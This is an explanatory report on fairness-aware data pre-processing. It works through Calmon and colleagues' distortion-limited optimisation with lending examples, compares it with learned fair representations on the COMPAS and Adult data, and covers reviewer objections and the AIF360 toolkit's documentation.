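Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers. Each record gives the borrower's group $G$, features $X$ such as credit band and age band, and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The bank has to sort continuous features into bands because the method needs a finite number of possible records. It then looks for a table of probabilities $p(\hat x,\hat y\mid g,x,y)$. Each entry is the chance that someone in group $g$ with features $x$ and outcome $y$ gets a new record with features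 $\hat x$ and outcome $\hat y$. The person's group does not change.

### The three parts of the method

**Discrimination control** limits how much the new outcome $\hat Y$ may depend on group membership. For both outcomes and every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$, the method requires

$$\left|\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid G=g)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid G=g')}-1\right|\le\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, no group's default rate may be more than 1.1 times another's. The bank can instead compare every group with a single target rate. This requires fewer constraints, but someone has to choose the target, and Calmon and colleagues warn that using the original overall rate may perpetuate bias in the data.

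The ratio comes from the 80% rule, a US guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of discrimination. That corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.25. The constraint is stricter than the guideline because it also covers unfavourable outcomes. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, it passes the 80% rule but refuses the second group twice as often. Like the log-ratio distance, the constraint detects large relative gaps in rare outcomes, but it can be too strict when rates are very low. Default rates of 0.1% and 0.2% violate the constraint even though they differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

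The tolerance $\epsilon$ also limits how accurately someone can guess a person's group from their outcome alone. Suppose groups $a$ and $b$ are the same size, and 60% of $a$ and 36% of $b$ defaulted. Guessing $a$ for defaulters and $b$ for everyone else is right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Calmon and colleagues prove that discrimination control limits the accuracy of any such guess to $1+\epsilon$ times that of a blind guess. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, such a guess could be right at most 55% of the time.

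The groups can be defined by combinations of attributes, such as Black women and White men. Fair affirmative action could not handle such groups. Controlling the rate for every combination also controls the rates for each attribute separately, because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for the groups of women.

**The distortion constraint** limits the change to each person's record. The bank chooses a distortion measure $\delta$, which gives a cost to every possible change and a cost of zero to no change. For every combination of group, features and outcome, the average cost must stay within a budget $c$:

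$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big((x,y),(\hat X,\hat Y)\big)\mid G=g,\,X=x,\,Y=y\big]\le c_{g,x,y}$$

The bank can give some people a smaller budget than others, or a budget of zero, which leaves their records alone. If every undesirable change counts as 1 and every other change as 0, the budget is the highest permitted probability of an undesirable change. Because the budget limits only the average, changes that count for much more than the budget can still happen occasionally. For example, a budget of 0.5 allows a change that counts as 10 to happen one time in 20.

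**Closeness to the original data** is the quantity the method optimises. Among all the tables that satisfy both constraints, it chooses the one that minimises

$$\Delta\big(P_{\hat X,\hat Y},\,P_{X,Y}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ measures the difference between two distributions, for example by total variation distance. The aim is for a model trained on the new records to resemble one trained on the old records. The measure covers the population as a whole and ignores who belongs to which group, so moving defaults from one group's records to another's doesn't count against closeness.

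### Why the distortion constraint is essential

Without a limit on distortion, nothing would stop the bank from using the random draw from the whole population mentioned earlier:

$$p(\hat x,\hat y\mid g,x,y)=P(X=\hat x,\,Y=\hat y)$$

The new records would have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, so $\Delta$ would be zero. Every group would have the same default rate, so the discrimination would also be zero. But in the population above, where 48% of people defaulted, every borrower who had repaid would have a 48% chance of a record showing a default. The bank would also judge each new applicant on someone else's features.

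The Lipschitz condition would allow this scheme. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) criticises the condition for permitting identical treatment of very different people. It argues that being treated like a much less qualified person is hardly fairer than being treated quite differently from someone equally qualified. It therefore suggests that differences in outcome should match differences between people as closely as possible, not just stay below them.

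A limit on the average distortion across the whole population would not be enough either. If that limit were 0.5, the 1% of people who shared some rare combination could have an average distortion of 50. Calmon and colleagues prevent this by applying the limit to each combination. Their limit depends only on the table of probabilities, so it holds even for combinations that never occurred in the training data.

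### Finding the best transformation

The unknowns are the entries in the table. The distribution of new records is a weighted sum of these entries, with weights given by the frequencies in the original data. So is each group's new default rate. The distortion constraint is also linear, whatever the distortion measure:

$$\sum_{\hat x,\hat y}p(\hat x,\hat y\mid g,x,y)\,\delta\big((x,y),(\hat x,\hat y)\big)\le c_{g,x,y}$$

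Multiplying both sides of the discrimination control constraint by the rate in the denominator makes it linear. If $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the whole problem is then a linear program, like the one in the 2012 proposal.

Other choices of $\Delta$ make the problem convex, which means that if no small change improves a solution, no other solution is better. Standard software can find such a solution. Calmon and colleagues prove that the problem is convex whenever $\Delta$ is convex in the new distribution and the measure of discrimination is quasiconvex, which is a weaker condition. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) groups the method with others that use optimal transport to move each group's data towards a common distribution.

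The size of the problem depends on how many kinds of record are possible. With 18 combinations of features, two outcomes and four groups, there are 144 kinds of record, and each can be changed to any of the 36 combinations of features and outcome. That gives 5,184 unknowns, however many customers the bank has, whereas the number of constraints in the 2012 linear program grows with the square of the number of people. But adding one yes-or-no feature quadruples the number of unknowns, so the method suits data with a few coarse features.

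The distortion constraint and discrimination control may also be impossible to satisfy together. Either can be satisfied alone, the first by leaving every record unchanged and the second by replacing every record at random. Calmon and colleagues explain in a short summary of their software that it first checks whether the user's settings allow any solution.

### How large the budget must be

A simple formula gives the smallest workable budget in one important case. The derivation is this report's own and uses only the two constraints above. Suppose a bad outcome, such as default, has rate $r_a$ in group $a$ and a lower rate $r_b$ in group $b$. Removing a bad outcome from someone's record counts $k$ against their budget, which is $c$ for everyone, and the bank may not add a bad outcome to anyone's record.

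1. Each person in group $a$ with a bad outcome can lose it with probability at most $c/k$, because a higher probability would exceed the budget.
2. The new rate in group $a$ is therefore at least $r_a(1-c/k)$.
3. The new rate in group $b$ is at most $r_b$, because the bank can't add bad outcomes.
4. Discrimination control requires the new rate in $a$ to be at most $1+\epsilon$ times the new rate in $b$, so $r_a(1-c/k)\le(1+\epsilon)r_b$.

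Rearranging gives

$$c\ge k\left(1-(1+\epsilon)\frac{r_b}{r_a}\right)$$

With default rates of 0.60 and 0.36, a cost of 2 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the budget must be at least 0.68. At that minimum, the bank removes about a third of the defaults in group $a$. Exact equality would need a budget of 0.8. Changes to features use the same budget, so a transformation that also alters credit bands may need a larger one.

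The initial draft by Calmon and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. In their records of reoffending, group rates ranged from 36.7% to 59.3%, and they found no solution at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2 when the budget was 0.25. The formula puts the boundary at 0.21 if removing an offence costs 1, but at 0.41 if it costs 2, as the draft states. The actual calculation therefore probably used a cost of 1.

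The bank needs much of this budget only because it is not allowed to add bad outcomes. If it could also add defaults to group $b$'s records, at the same cost of 2, it would need a budget of just 0.31. The table compares four transformations of the population above, ignoring features.

| | Default rate in $a$ | Default rate in $b$ | Distance from the original data | Chance that a repaid loan becomes a default |
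|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw for everyone | 48% | 48% | 0 | 48% |
| Removing defaults in $a$ | 39.6% | 36% | 0.102 | 0 |
| Removing defaults in $a$ and adding them in $b$ | 50.6% | 46.0% | 0.003 | 16% in $b$, 0 in $a$ |

Adding defaults also keeps the data much closer to the original, because the overall default rate hardly changes. Without further constraints, the method will therefore tend to move bad outcomes from one group to the other. A bank that finds it unacceptable to mark people who repaid as defaulters has to forbid this through the distortion measure, and then accept a larger budget and data that differ more from the original.

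The ban also makes the target-rate version of discrimination control unsuitable here. If both groups' default rates must be within 10% of the original overall rate of 48%, group $b$ needs a rate of at least 43.2%. Without adding defaults, the bank can't raise that rate above 36%, however large the budget.

In *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) analysed a related trade-off between discrimination and prediction error. They keep the classifier fixed and change the features it receives to minimise discrimination while keeping the average prediction error below a limit. They prove that the lowest achievable discrimination falls as the limit rises, until it reaches zero, and that each equal increase in the limit reduces it by no more than the one before. If the limit is too low, the problem has no solution. Their main measure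 of discrimination compares people with the same true outcome, but they show that the same properties hold for statistical parity.

Their limit, however, applies to errors in the predictions, so a person's record can still change drastically. For example, they prove that rewriting features can achieve anything achievable by adjusting the classifier's decisions afterwards, provided the classifier is certain to accept some records and certain to reject others. The rewriting can then force a decision by replacing a person's record with one of these. A distortion constraint on records is meant to prevent such substitutions.

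### Training and application

The bank first solves the optimisation problem, rewrites its old records and trains a model to predict the rewritten outcomes from the rewritten features and each person's group. When someone new applies, the bank rewrites their features before giving them to the model.

New applicants have no outcome yet, so the bank has to average over what might happen:

$$p(\hat x\mid g,x)=\sum_{y,\hat y}p(\hat x,\hat y\mid g,x,y)\,P(Y=y\mid G=g,X=x)$$

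Suppose that in the training data, people in group $a$ and a given credit band moved up a band with probability 0.4 if they had defaulted and 0.1 if they had repaid. If 30% of these people default, a new applicant from the same group and band moves up with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The distortion limit averages in the same way. If moving up a band counts as a distortion of 1, and the limits were 0.4 for defaulters and 0.1 for people who repaid, the limit for the new applicant is 0.19. An applicant who will repay may face nearly twice the distortion that the bank allowed for such people in training. If the limit doesn't depend on the outcome, it stays the same for new applicants.

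Discrimination control carries over to the model only if the model reproduces the probabilities in the new data. This is a strong assumption, because many models turn probabilities into decisions with a cut-off. Suppose 50% of each of two equally large groups have a favourable outcome in the new data, as follows.

| | Share with a degree | Favourable outcome with a degree | Favourable outcome without a degree | Overall |
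|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $a$ | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Group $b$ | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |

A model that is given each person's group can reproduce these figures exactly by drawing each decision at random with the right probability. But if it approves everyone whose chance of approval is at least 50%, it approves only people with degrees, which means 20% of group $a$ and 80% of group $b$, even though the data were perfectly balanced. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents the AIF360 fairness toolkit's version of the method, therefore specifies that the guarantee covers the dataset and not the model's outcomes.

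### Hiding the protected attribute from the model

The law may forbid a bank from giving its model the applicant's group, in which case the model has to learn one set of chances for everyone. In the degree example, the chance of a favourable outcome, averaged over both groups, is 66% for people with degrees and 34% for people without. Even without a cut-off, the model approves 40.4% of group $a$ and 59.6% of group $b$. A gap of 19 percentage points has returned because more people in group $b$ have degrees.

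In general, the approval rate in group $g$ is now

$$\sum_{\hat x}P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat X=\hat x)\,P(\hat X=\hat x\mid G=g)$$

where $\hat Y=1$ is the favourable outcome. This equals the group's rate in the new data if the new outcome depends on the group only through the new features, so that people with the same new features have the same chances whichever group they belong to. Calmon and colleagues therefore add this requirement to the optimisation. The problem is then no longer convex, because it multiplies two unknown quantities: the chance of getting certain features and the chance of an outcome given those features.

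They propose two ways round this. The first keeps the original relationship between features and outcomes and optimises only the changes to features. For a broad family of closeness measures, this choice best preserves the original data, and the bank can keep using a model trained on the original records. But with that relationship fixed, there may be no transformation that satisfies the constraints. The second optimises one of the two quantities while holding the other fixed, then swaps them and repeats. No step makes the solution worse, but the process can stop at one that is not the best overall.

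Under either approach, hiding the group means correcting features instead of outcomes. In the degree example, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in the share of people with degrees, 60 points, multiplied by the difference a degree makes to a person's chances of approval, 32 points. If the bank keeps that difference fixed, it can halve the gap in approval rates only by halving the gap in recorded degrees. To do that, it would have to invent or delete degrees in many people's records, which uses up the distortion budget.

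The transformation still needs each applicant's group as an input, even if the model doesn't. Khodadadian and colleagues show that having this information never worsens the best achievable result, and they report that it can bring considerable improvement. They treat using it as permissible because the protected attribute must be withheld only from the classifier. That view seems optimistic for hiring, because Title VII bans adjusting test scores by group.

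### How much data the guarantees need

The bank never knows the true distribution of its customers. It estimates it from past records, so the constraints might hold for those records but fail for new applicants. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the published version of the paper, give a limit on how badly this can go wrong. With $n$ records and $m$ possible combinations of group, features and outcome, the discrimination and the distance from the original data both exceed their training values by at most a constant times

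$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}\log\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)+\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. The distortion constraint doesn't need such a correction, because it depends only on the table of probabilities.

The proof first uses a standard counting argument to show that the estimated distribution is unlikely to be far from the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions. Applying the same random transformation to both distributions can't increase that divergence. Finally, if the divergence is small, so are the errors in the rates and in the total variation distance. For the rates, this last step requires every combination of group and outcome to be reasonably common. If only a few members of a group defaulted, the estimate of its default rate is poor and the guarantee is weak.

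The worst-case limit is loose for datasets of ordinary size. With 144 combinations, 5,000 records and 95% confidence, the constants in the draft's proof allow the total variation distance to exceed its training value by up to 1.03, although the distance can never be more than 1. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would take about 5.3 million records. Typical errors are much smaller, and a simpler calculation shows that the excess is at most 0.17 on average with 5,000 records. But $m$ doubles with every yes-or-no feature, so the data needed grow exponentially with the number of features. Calmon and colleagues suggest merging similar records into clusters when there are too few records.

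### Two identical people from different groups

If the distortion measure is a true metric, the distortion constraint also implies a limit on how far apart two people can end up. This derivation, too, is the report's own. Take two people with the same original record $r$, one from group $a$ and one from group $b$, and call their new records $R_a$ and $R_b$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\delta(R_a,R_b)\le\delta(R_a,r)+\delta(r,R_b)$$

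Each term on the right is at most $c$ on average, so the two people end up at most $2c$ apart on average. If they start a distance $t$ apart, the limit is $t+2c$. This limit has the same form as Xu and Strohmer's result in the previous section, but it applies to people's records instead of the predictions made about them.

Identical people can reach the limit. Suppose a change of one credit band counts as 1 and the budget $c$ is 0.5. The transformation might move the person from $a$ up a band half the time and the person from $b$ down a band half the time. On average, they then end up one band apart, which equals $2c$.

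Not every distortion measure is a metric. In the one that Calmon and colleagues used for records of reoffending, removing an offence counts as a distortion of 2 and adding one counts as 10,000. If the transformation removes an offence from only one of two identical records, the distance between the results is therefore 2 or 10,000, depending on the direction, and the $2c$ limit doesn't apply.

Even when the limit applies, it does little to constrain decisions. Suppose both people start in band 5 and the bank lends to anyone in band 5 or above. The person from $a$ always gets a loan, while the person from $b$ gets one only half the time. They started out identical, so the Lipschitz condition would require their chances to be equal.

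The problem is worse with finer data. Suppose a band covers 50 points of credit score and each point of change counts as a distortion of 0.02, so that moving a full band still counts as 1. Under the same limit, the transformation can always raise one person's score from 700 to 725 and always lower the other's from 700 to 675. If the cut-off is 700, the first person always gets the loan and the second never does. The distortion constraint allows these changes, though the optimisation might not make them.

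The guarantee in Dwork and colleagues' 2012 proposal doesn't have this weakness, because it still holds after any later processing, including a cut-off. The distortion constraint requires only that the new records be close to each other. Scores of 725 and 675 may count as close, but the constraint doesn't limit how differently a later model treats them. It limits the Earthmover distance between two people's possible records, while the Lipschitz condition with total variation limits how distinguishable their outcomes are.

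Coarse data provide some protection against treating identical people differently. If every change to a record has size at least $s$, each person keeps their original record with probability at least $1-c/s$. The distributions of two identical people's transformed records are then at most $c/s$ apart in total variation distance, so a model that isn't given their groups can't make their chances differ by more than $c/s$. This limit is 0.5 when records change by whole credit bands, and the lending example reaches it. If records can change by single points, $c/s$ is 25, which is effectively no limit because chances can't differ by more than 1.

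The other remedy is a smooth model, in which a change in an applicant's features changes their chances by at most $K$ times the distortion. Identical people's chances then differ by at most $2Kc$, again provided that the model doesn't see their groups. But nothing in the method makes the model smooth. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) study what other users' models do with transformed data, and they have to assume smoothness to prove their guarantees. They acknowledge that tree-based models, which are popular for data like a bank's, may not satisfy this assumption.

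*On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI* (2020) objects that the method violates the individual fairness it is meant to satisfy, because it compares a person with randomly generated cases. This is too sweeping for people in the same group, since two members with the same features have the same chances of each new record, and so of each decision, whatever model the bank uses. The objection is stronger for people in different groups, because the method is designed to rewrite their records differently even when they are identical.

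## What experiments with distortion limits found

Calmon and colleagues tested their method against an earlier one that sets no limit on distortion, from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). That paper tried to combine individual fairness with statistical parity. Three of its five authors, Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, had also worked on the 2012 proposal. The team wanted to overcome two drawbacks of that proposal: someone has to supply the similarity metric, and the linear program covers only the people it starts with.

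### Describing people by prototypes

The 2013 method compares each person with a small set of prototypes, which are imaginary people with a value for every feature. The closer a person is to a prototype, the more likely the method is to assign them to it. If $v_k$ is prototype $k$ and $d$ is a distance, person $x$ gets prototype $k$ with probability

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

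Each prototype has a prediction between 0 and 1, such as the chance of repaying a loan. A person's prediction is the average of the prototypes' predictions, weighted by the person's probability of being assigned to each prototype. For example, someone with a 30% chance of being assigned to a prototype with a prediction of 0.2 and a 70% chance of being assigned to one with a prediction of 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.69.

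An algorithm chooses the prototypes and their predictions to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$L=A_zL_z+A_xL_x+A_yL_y$$

The first term, $L_z$, adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' average probabilities of getting each prototype, so it is zero under statistical parity. The second, $L_x$, measures how much information the prototypes lose, by reconstructing each person's features from a weighted average of the prototypes and adding up the squared errors. The third, $L_y$, measures errors in predicting the outcome. The constants $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$ weight the three terms.

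If $L_z$ is zero, both groups have the same average prediction, but a person's prototype probabilities can still reveal their group. Suppose everyone in group $S$ has the 30% and 70% chances above, while in group $T$ 30% of people are almost certain to get the first prototype and 70% are almost certain to get the second. Both groups average 0.69, but anyone whose probabilities are 30% and 70% is in $S$, and everyone else is in $T$. A lender that approves people with predictions of at least 0.5 will approve all of $S$ but only 70% of $T$.

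The loss has no term that compares two individuals. Instead, Zemel and colleagues rely on the fact that people with similar features are at similar distances from each prototype, and so have similar chances of being assigned to it. Their formula closely resembles the exponential mechanism, with prototypes in place of other people. If $d$ were a true metric, the log-ratio distance between two people's prototype probabilities would be at most twice the distance between the two people.

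But the method adds up squared differences between features, which violates the triangle inequality, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose there is one feature, and the two prototypes have values of 0 and 4. A person at 2 is equally far from both and gets a prediction of 0.55. A person at 2.5 has squared distances of 6.25 and 2.25, which gives them a 98% chance of being assigned to the second prototype and a prediction of 0.89. With ordinary distances, their prediction would be 0.71.

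The algorithm also learns a separate weight for each feature in each group. This helps in cases like the economics students, where the same choice of subject means different things in different groups. In census data, the feature whose weight differed most between men and women was whether a person had never married. The drawback is that two people with identical features can get different predictions because they belong to different groups.

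### The 2013 results

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They predicted the credit ratings of 1,000 German bank customers, whether 45,222 people in the Adult census data had high incomes, and whether 147,473 patients would be hospitalized in a given year. The protected attribute was sex in the census data and age in the other two. They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods.

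On all three datasets, the new method made the gap between groups very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. In the census data, men's and women's average chances of being assigned to any one prototype differed by at most 0.0027. A version of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, did well on the census data after the researchers changed some training labels to equalise the groups, but it did much worse on the larger hospital dataset.

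The researchers also wanted different vendors to use the same representation for different purposes. They trained the prototypes to predict income, with age left out of the data, and then used people's prototype probabilities to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the original features, this reduced accuracy by less than 7% and the gap between men and women by more than 97%.

The method also had the best individual fairness on all three datasets, as measured by a score that Zemel and colleagues introduced. They thought this was probably because the loss rewards keeping information about each person. Averaging over prototypes may also have helped, since it smooths predictions and smoother predictions score higher.

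### What the consistency score misses

This is the consistency score that Zhou later used, which compares each person's prediction with the average for their nearest neighbours. The formula in the 2013 paper uses the neighbours' total instead of their average. That must be a mistake, because with five neighbours a model that predicted 1 for everyone would score 0.2, while one that predicted 0 for everyone would score 1. Older documentation for the toolkit AIF360 has the same formula, but a later version uses the average.

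Even the corrected score can miss large differences when predictions are probabilities. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of a loan, and four neighbours have chances of 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%. The neighbours average 50%, so the applicant's treatment looks perfectly consistent, although it differs from every neighbour's by 40 percentage points. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* describes this kind of cancellation. It also proves that if the Lipschitz condition holds between neighbours, nobody's prediction can be far from their neighbourhood's average.

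Differences between yes-or-no predictions cannot cancel out, because every neighbour whose prediction differs from a person's differs in the same direction. But these predictions don't show how far apart the underlying chances are. With a cut-off of 50%, people with chances of 49% and 51% get different predictions, while people with chances of 51% and 99% get the same one.

Another problem is that the score compares each person with a fixed number of neighbours, even if nobody in the data resembles them. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* instead uses everyone within a chosen distance. A person with no neighbours then automatically gets a perfect result, so the paper separately reports how many people have neighbours. Under either approach, adding or removing other people can change someone's score even if their own prediction stays the same.

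Small errors in the data can have the same effect. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, supposes that each record moves by at most $\epsilon$. The distance between two people then changes by at most $2\epsilon$, so a person will keep the same neighbours if the nearest non-neighbour is more than $4\epsilon$ farther away than the farthest neighbour. For example, if someone's tenth-nearest neighbour is 0.3 away and the eleventh-nearest person is 0.5 away, the ten neighbours stay the same as long as every record moves by less than 0.05.

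Maity tested this on the Adult data, bank marketing records and COMPAS, keeping the model's predictions fixed. Neighbours changed much more often in COMPAS than in the other two, which made its fairness results less stable. Checking only the neighbour treated most differently gave less stable results than using an average or a median. This is awkward because the Lipschitz condition also concerns the worst pair.

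An overall score doesn't show who is treated inconsistently either. The people treated unlike their neighbours might come from every group or all belong to one minority. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?*, adapt individual scores to measure how the harm is spread between groups, while keeping the evidence about each person. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* reports similar concerns from Waller and colleagues, who also warned that consistency is sensitive to the choice of distance. The paper still uses the consistency score because the score is simple.

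### Rewriting records of reoffending

Calmon and colleagues first tested their own method on about 5,000 records that the news organisation ProPublica had released after investigating COMPAS. They did not change the tool's risk scores. Instead, they rewrote the records of who had reoffended, along with three features:

- age: under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45
- previous offences: none, one to three, or more than three
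- current charge: felony or misdemeanour

The protected groups were the four combinations of sex and race, with race limited to African-American and Caucasian. The researchers set these penalties:

| Change to a record | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Moving age or previous offences to the next category | 1 |
| Changing the charge | 2 |
| Removing a reoffence | 2 |
| Moving age or previous offences by two categories | 10,000 |
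| Adding a reoffence | 10,000 |

For a record with several changed features, they squared the features' penalties and added them up.

A distortion budget of 0.25 allowed no solution when the discrimination limit $\epsilon$ was about 0.2. When $\epsilon$ was about 0.6, the original records already satisfied the limit. The main results come from experiments with a budget of 0.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1.

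| Recorded reoffending rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The method lowered the men's rates only as far as the limit required, to 1.1 times the lowest rate, and left the women's rates unchanged. These figures, too, are consistent with a penalty of 1 for removing a reoffence, but not with the stated penalty of 2. A penalty of 2 would have kept the rate for African-American men at 44.5% or above, at least 1.21 times the rate for Caucasian women.

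To reach 40.4%, the method had to remove about 32% of the recorded reoffences by African-American men and 6% of those by Caucasian men. It was therefore about five times as likely to remove a reoffence from an African-American man's record as from a Caucasian man's. This could correct a biased record or falsify an accurate one, depending on how well the data measured reoffending. Calmon and colleagues presented the experiment as a test of technical feasibility and said they were not commenting on the social questions.

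The method also changed people's ages. It moved some African-American men under 25 into the 25 to 45 category, including some who had not reoffended. It made both kinds of change for young men who had reoffended, but with lower probability for Caucasian men than for African-American men.

Changes like these can raise a category's reoffending rate even if the method never adds a reoffence to anyone's record. If 40 of 100 middle-aged men reoffended and the method moves ten young reoffenders into their category, the rate rises from 40% to about 45%. In the rewritten data, the rate rose for middle-aged Caucasian men with one to three previous offences. A model trained on these records could therefore treat such men as riskier, although their own reoffending had not changed.

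### Permitted changes to census records

For the Adult data, Calmon and colleagues used limits on probabilities instead of an average penalty. The features were age in decades and education in years, and the outcome was whether a person had a high income. They defined three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Lowering income, with the same age and at most one more year of education | 10% |
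| Moving age by a decade, with at most one more year of education, whatever happens to income | 5% |
| Moving age by more than a decade, lowering education, or raising it by more than a year | 0 |

All other changes were unrestricted. The method could change any number of low incomes to high ones, provided that age stayed the same and education rose by at most a year. The distortion constraint therefore protected people from losing a high income in the data but did not limit how many gained one. Both kinds of error matter for a bank that uses income to decide on loans, since a false high income could lead someone to borrow more than they can repay.

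The researchers divided people by sex and by race (White or minority) and required each group's rate of high incomes to be within 15% of the original overall rate. The method raised the rate for women, most strongly for educated older women and for younger women with only eight years of education. It also lowered the rate for men, but by much less. Minorities gained less than women, partly because roughly the same adjustment could not suit both minority men and minority women.

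The rewritten data was very close to the original, at a distance of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, but this measure does not account for which group each record belongs to.

### Accuracy and the comparison with learned representations

In the published version, Calmon and colleagues tested models trained on the rewritten data. This time they used one protected attribute for each dataset, race for 7,214 COMPAS records and sex for 32,561 people in the Adult data, because the 2013 method handles only two groups. They trained logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and set $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and 0.1. The distortion budget for COMPAS was 0.4 for African-American people and 0.3 for Caucasian people.

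The experiments compared four approaches: leaving the data unchanged, deleting the protected attribute, learning fair representations, and altering the data within a distortion limit. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it. They measured discrimination by the relative difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

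On COMPAS, deleting race barely affected accuracy and reduced discrimination somewhat, but much remained because other features were correlated with race. Learned representations reduced discrimination further and still predicted well. The distortion-limited method brought discrimination close to the chosen limit, but lost more accuracy than learned representations.

Calmon and colleagues suggest that the older method did better because it can use any representation, whereas theirs has to produce records of the same kind as the originals and stay within the distortion limits. They note that looser limits could increase accuracy. Some loss of accuracy also comes from the test itself, which compares predictions with the original outcomes. If those outcomes differ between groups, a model whose predictions are nearly independent of group will usually get more of them wrong.

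The results for the Adult data were different. Deleting the sex attribute reduced discrimination considerably, and the distortion-limited method brought it closer to the target, again with some loss of accuracy. Learned representations with the recommended settings reduced discrimination only a little. Other settings could reduce it much further, but with a large loss of accuracy.

The two papers measured discrimination differently, which may explain why this result appears to contradict those from 2013. The 2013 paper used the gap in percentage points, while the 2017 paper used the relative difference. If a model predicts high incomes for 4% of men and 2% of women, the gap is only 2 percentage points, but the relative difference is 100%. The 2017 experiment also used 31 yes-or-no features from the Adult data, compared with 103 in 2013.

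### The reviewers' objections

The conference published four reviews of the paper by Calmon and colleagues, who answered some of the criticisms in the final text. One reviewer worried that a limit on average distortion would still let a few people's features change drastically. A loan applicant who was originally very suitable might be refused because of an unlucky random draw.

The method can prevent this if the designer knows which changes to forbid. In the COMPAS experiment, a penalty of 10,000 and a budget of 0.4 limited each person's probability of a forbidden change to one in 25,000. In the Adult experiment, the largest changes had a probability of zero. But the method would not limit an extreme change that the designer forgot to penalise.

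Two reviewers pointed out that the limits on distortion and discrimination can conflict. One asked whether we can infer anything about a dataset if making it fair takes too much distortion. The final paper acknowledges that there may be no solution, but gives no general conditions for when this happens. The budget formula in the previous section, which depends on the penalties, gives a partial answer.

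The choice of penalties therefore matters. In the reoffending data, whether a penalty is set to 1 or 2 determines whether the main experiment has a solution. The reviewers asked how to set the penalties and how sensitive the results were to them. Calmon and colleagues replied in the final text that they had chosen values that seemed reasonable for a demonstration, without trying to optimise the results, and that users could adjust them. They did not report how the results would change with other values.

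Another reviewer saw no evidence that the method ensures individual fairness and asked for a comparison with learned representations on this point. The published experiments don't include one. Calmon and colleagues argue that the distortion measure explicitly maintains individual fairness, but it doesn't guarantee that identical people get the same decision. A consistency score has faults, but it would have compared each person's prediction with those of similar people.

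Reviewers also questioned the comparison between the two methods. The researchers had written their own version of the 2013 method because no code was available, and they ran it with the recommended settings instead of searching for the best ones. One reviewer thought the comparison was probably fair, since neither method had been tuned, but said it was unclear how well each could perform. Another thought learned representations were better on COMPAS and doubted that the new method was practical, because it lost more accuracy than switching from a random forest to a simpler model would.

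In the final paper, Calmon and colleagues argue that their method is easier to control than learned representations. A user can set the discrimination limit directly with $\epsilon$, whereas the effect of changing $A_z$ in the older method is harder to predict. They do not claim that their method performs better, since either method can reach different combinations of accuracy and discrimination with different settings.

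Two smaller criticisms also improved the paper. One reviewer objected that the theorem about sample size did not show the number of possible records, and the published bound includes it. Another asked how long the calculations took, and the final text reports that every experiment ran within minutes on an ordinary laptop.

### Later comparisons and the AIF360 version

One reviewer had wanted the method compared with ones that intervene during or after training. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) independently compares 17 methods that intervene before, during or after training, including the 2017 method and learned representations. Fifteen of the 17 come from ten algorithms in AIF360, because different settings of the same algorithm are counted as separate methods. Software engineering researchers developed the other two.

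According to *BiMi Sheets*, researchers often test new fairness methods against the same few older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, even when some of these would not be realistic choices in practice. Frequent use in comparisons is therefore not in itself a sign of quality. The paper also argues that no general ranking of methods is possible, because what counts as bias depends on the setting. This applies especially to a method whose penalties have to be set separately for each dataset.

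Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Kush Varshney, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also helped create the AIF360 toolkit. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced it, lists nine algorithms, including the 2017 method, under the name "optimized preprocessing", and learned representations.

Both methods are still in the toolkit, but its documentation omits much of what a user would need to choose between them. In 2025, *BiMi Sheets* found no information there on which types of dataset or protected attribute either method could handle. The paper also found no statement of whether optimised preprocessing guarantees fairness, although an expert could work this out for learned representations. A user who read only the documentation would therefore miss two of the main advantages that Calmon and colleagues saw in optimised preprocessing, namely that it can protect more than two groups and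 lets the user set an explicit limit on discrimination.

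## Obtaining the similarity metric, or learning without all of it

Calmon and colleagues left users to choose their own distortion penalties. Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or a civil rights organisation to provide the similarity metric, because a vendor such as a bank could justify almost any treatment if it decided who counts as similar. The metric would be public, so that people could challenge it and keep refining it. But they did not supply a metric for any real task, and they described justifying access to one as among the most challenging parts of their framework.

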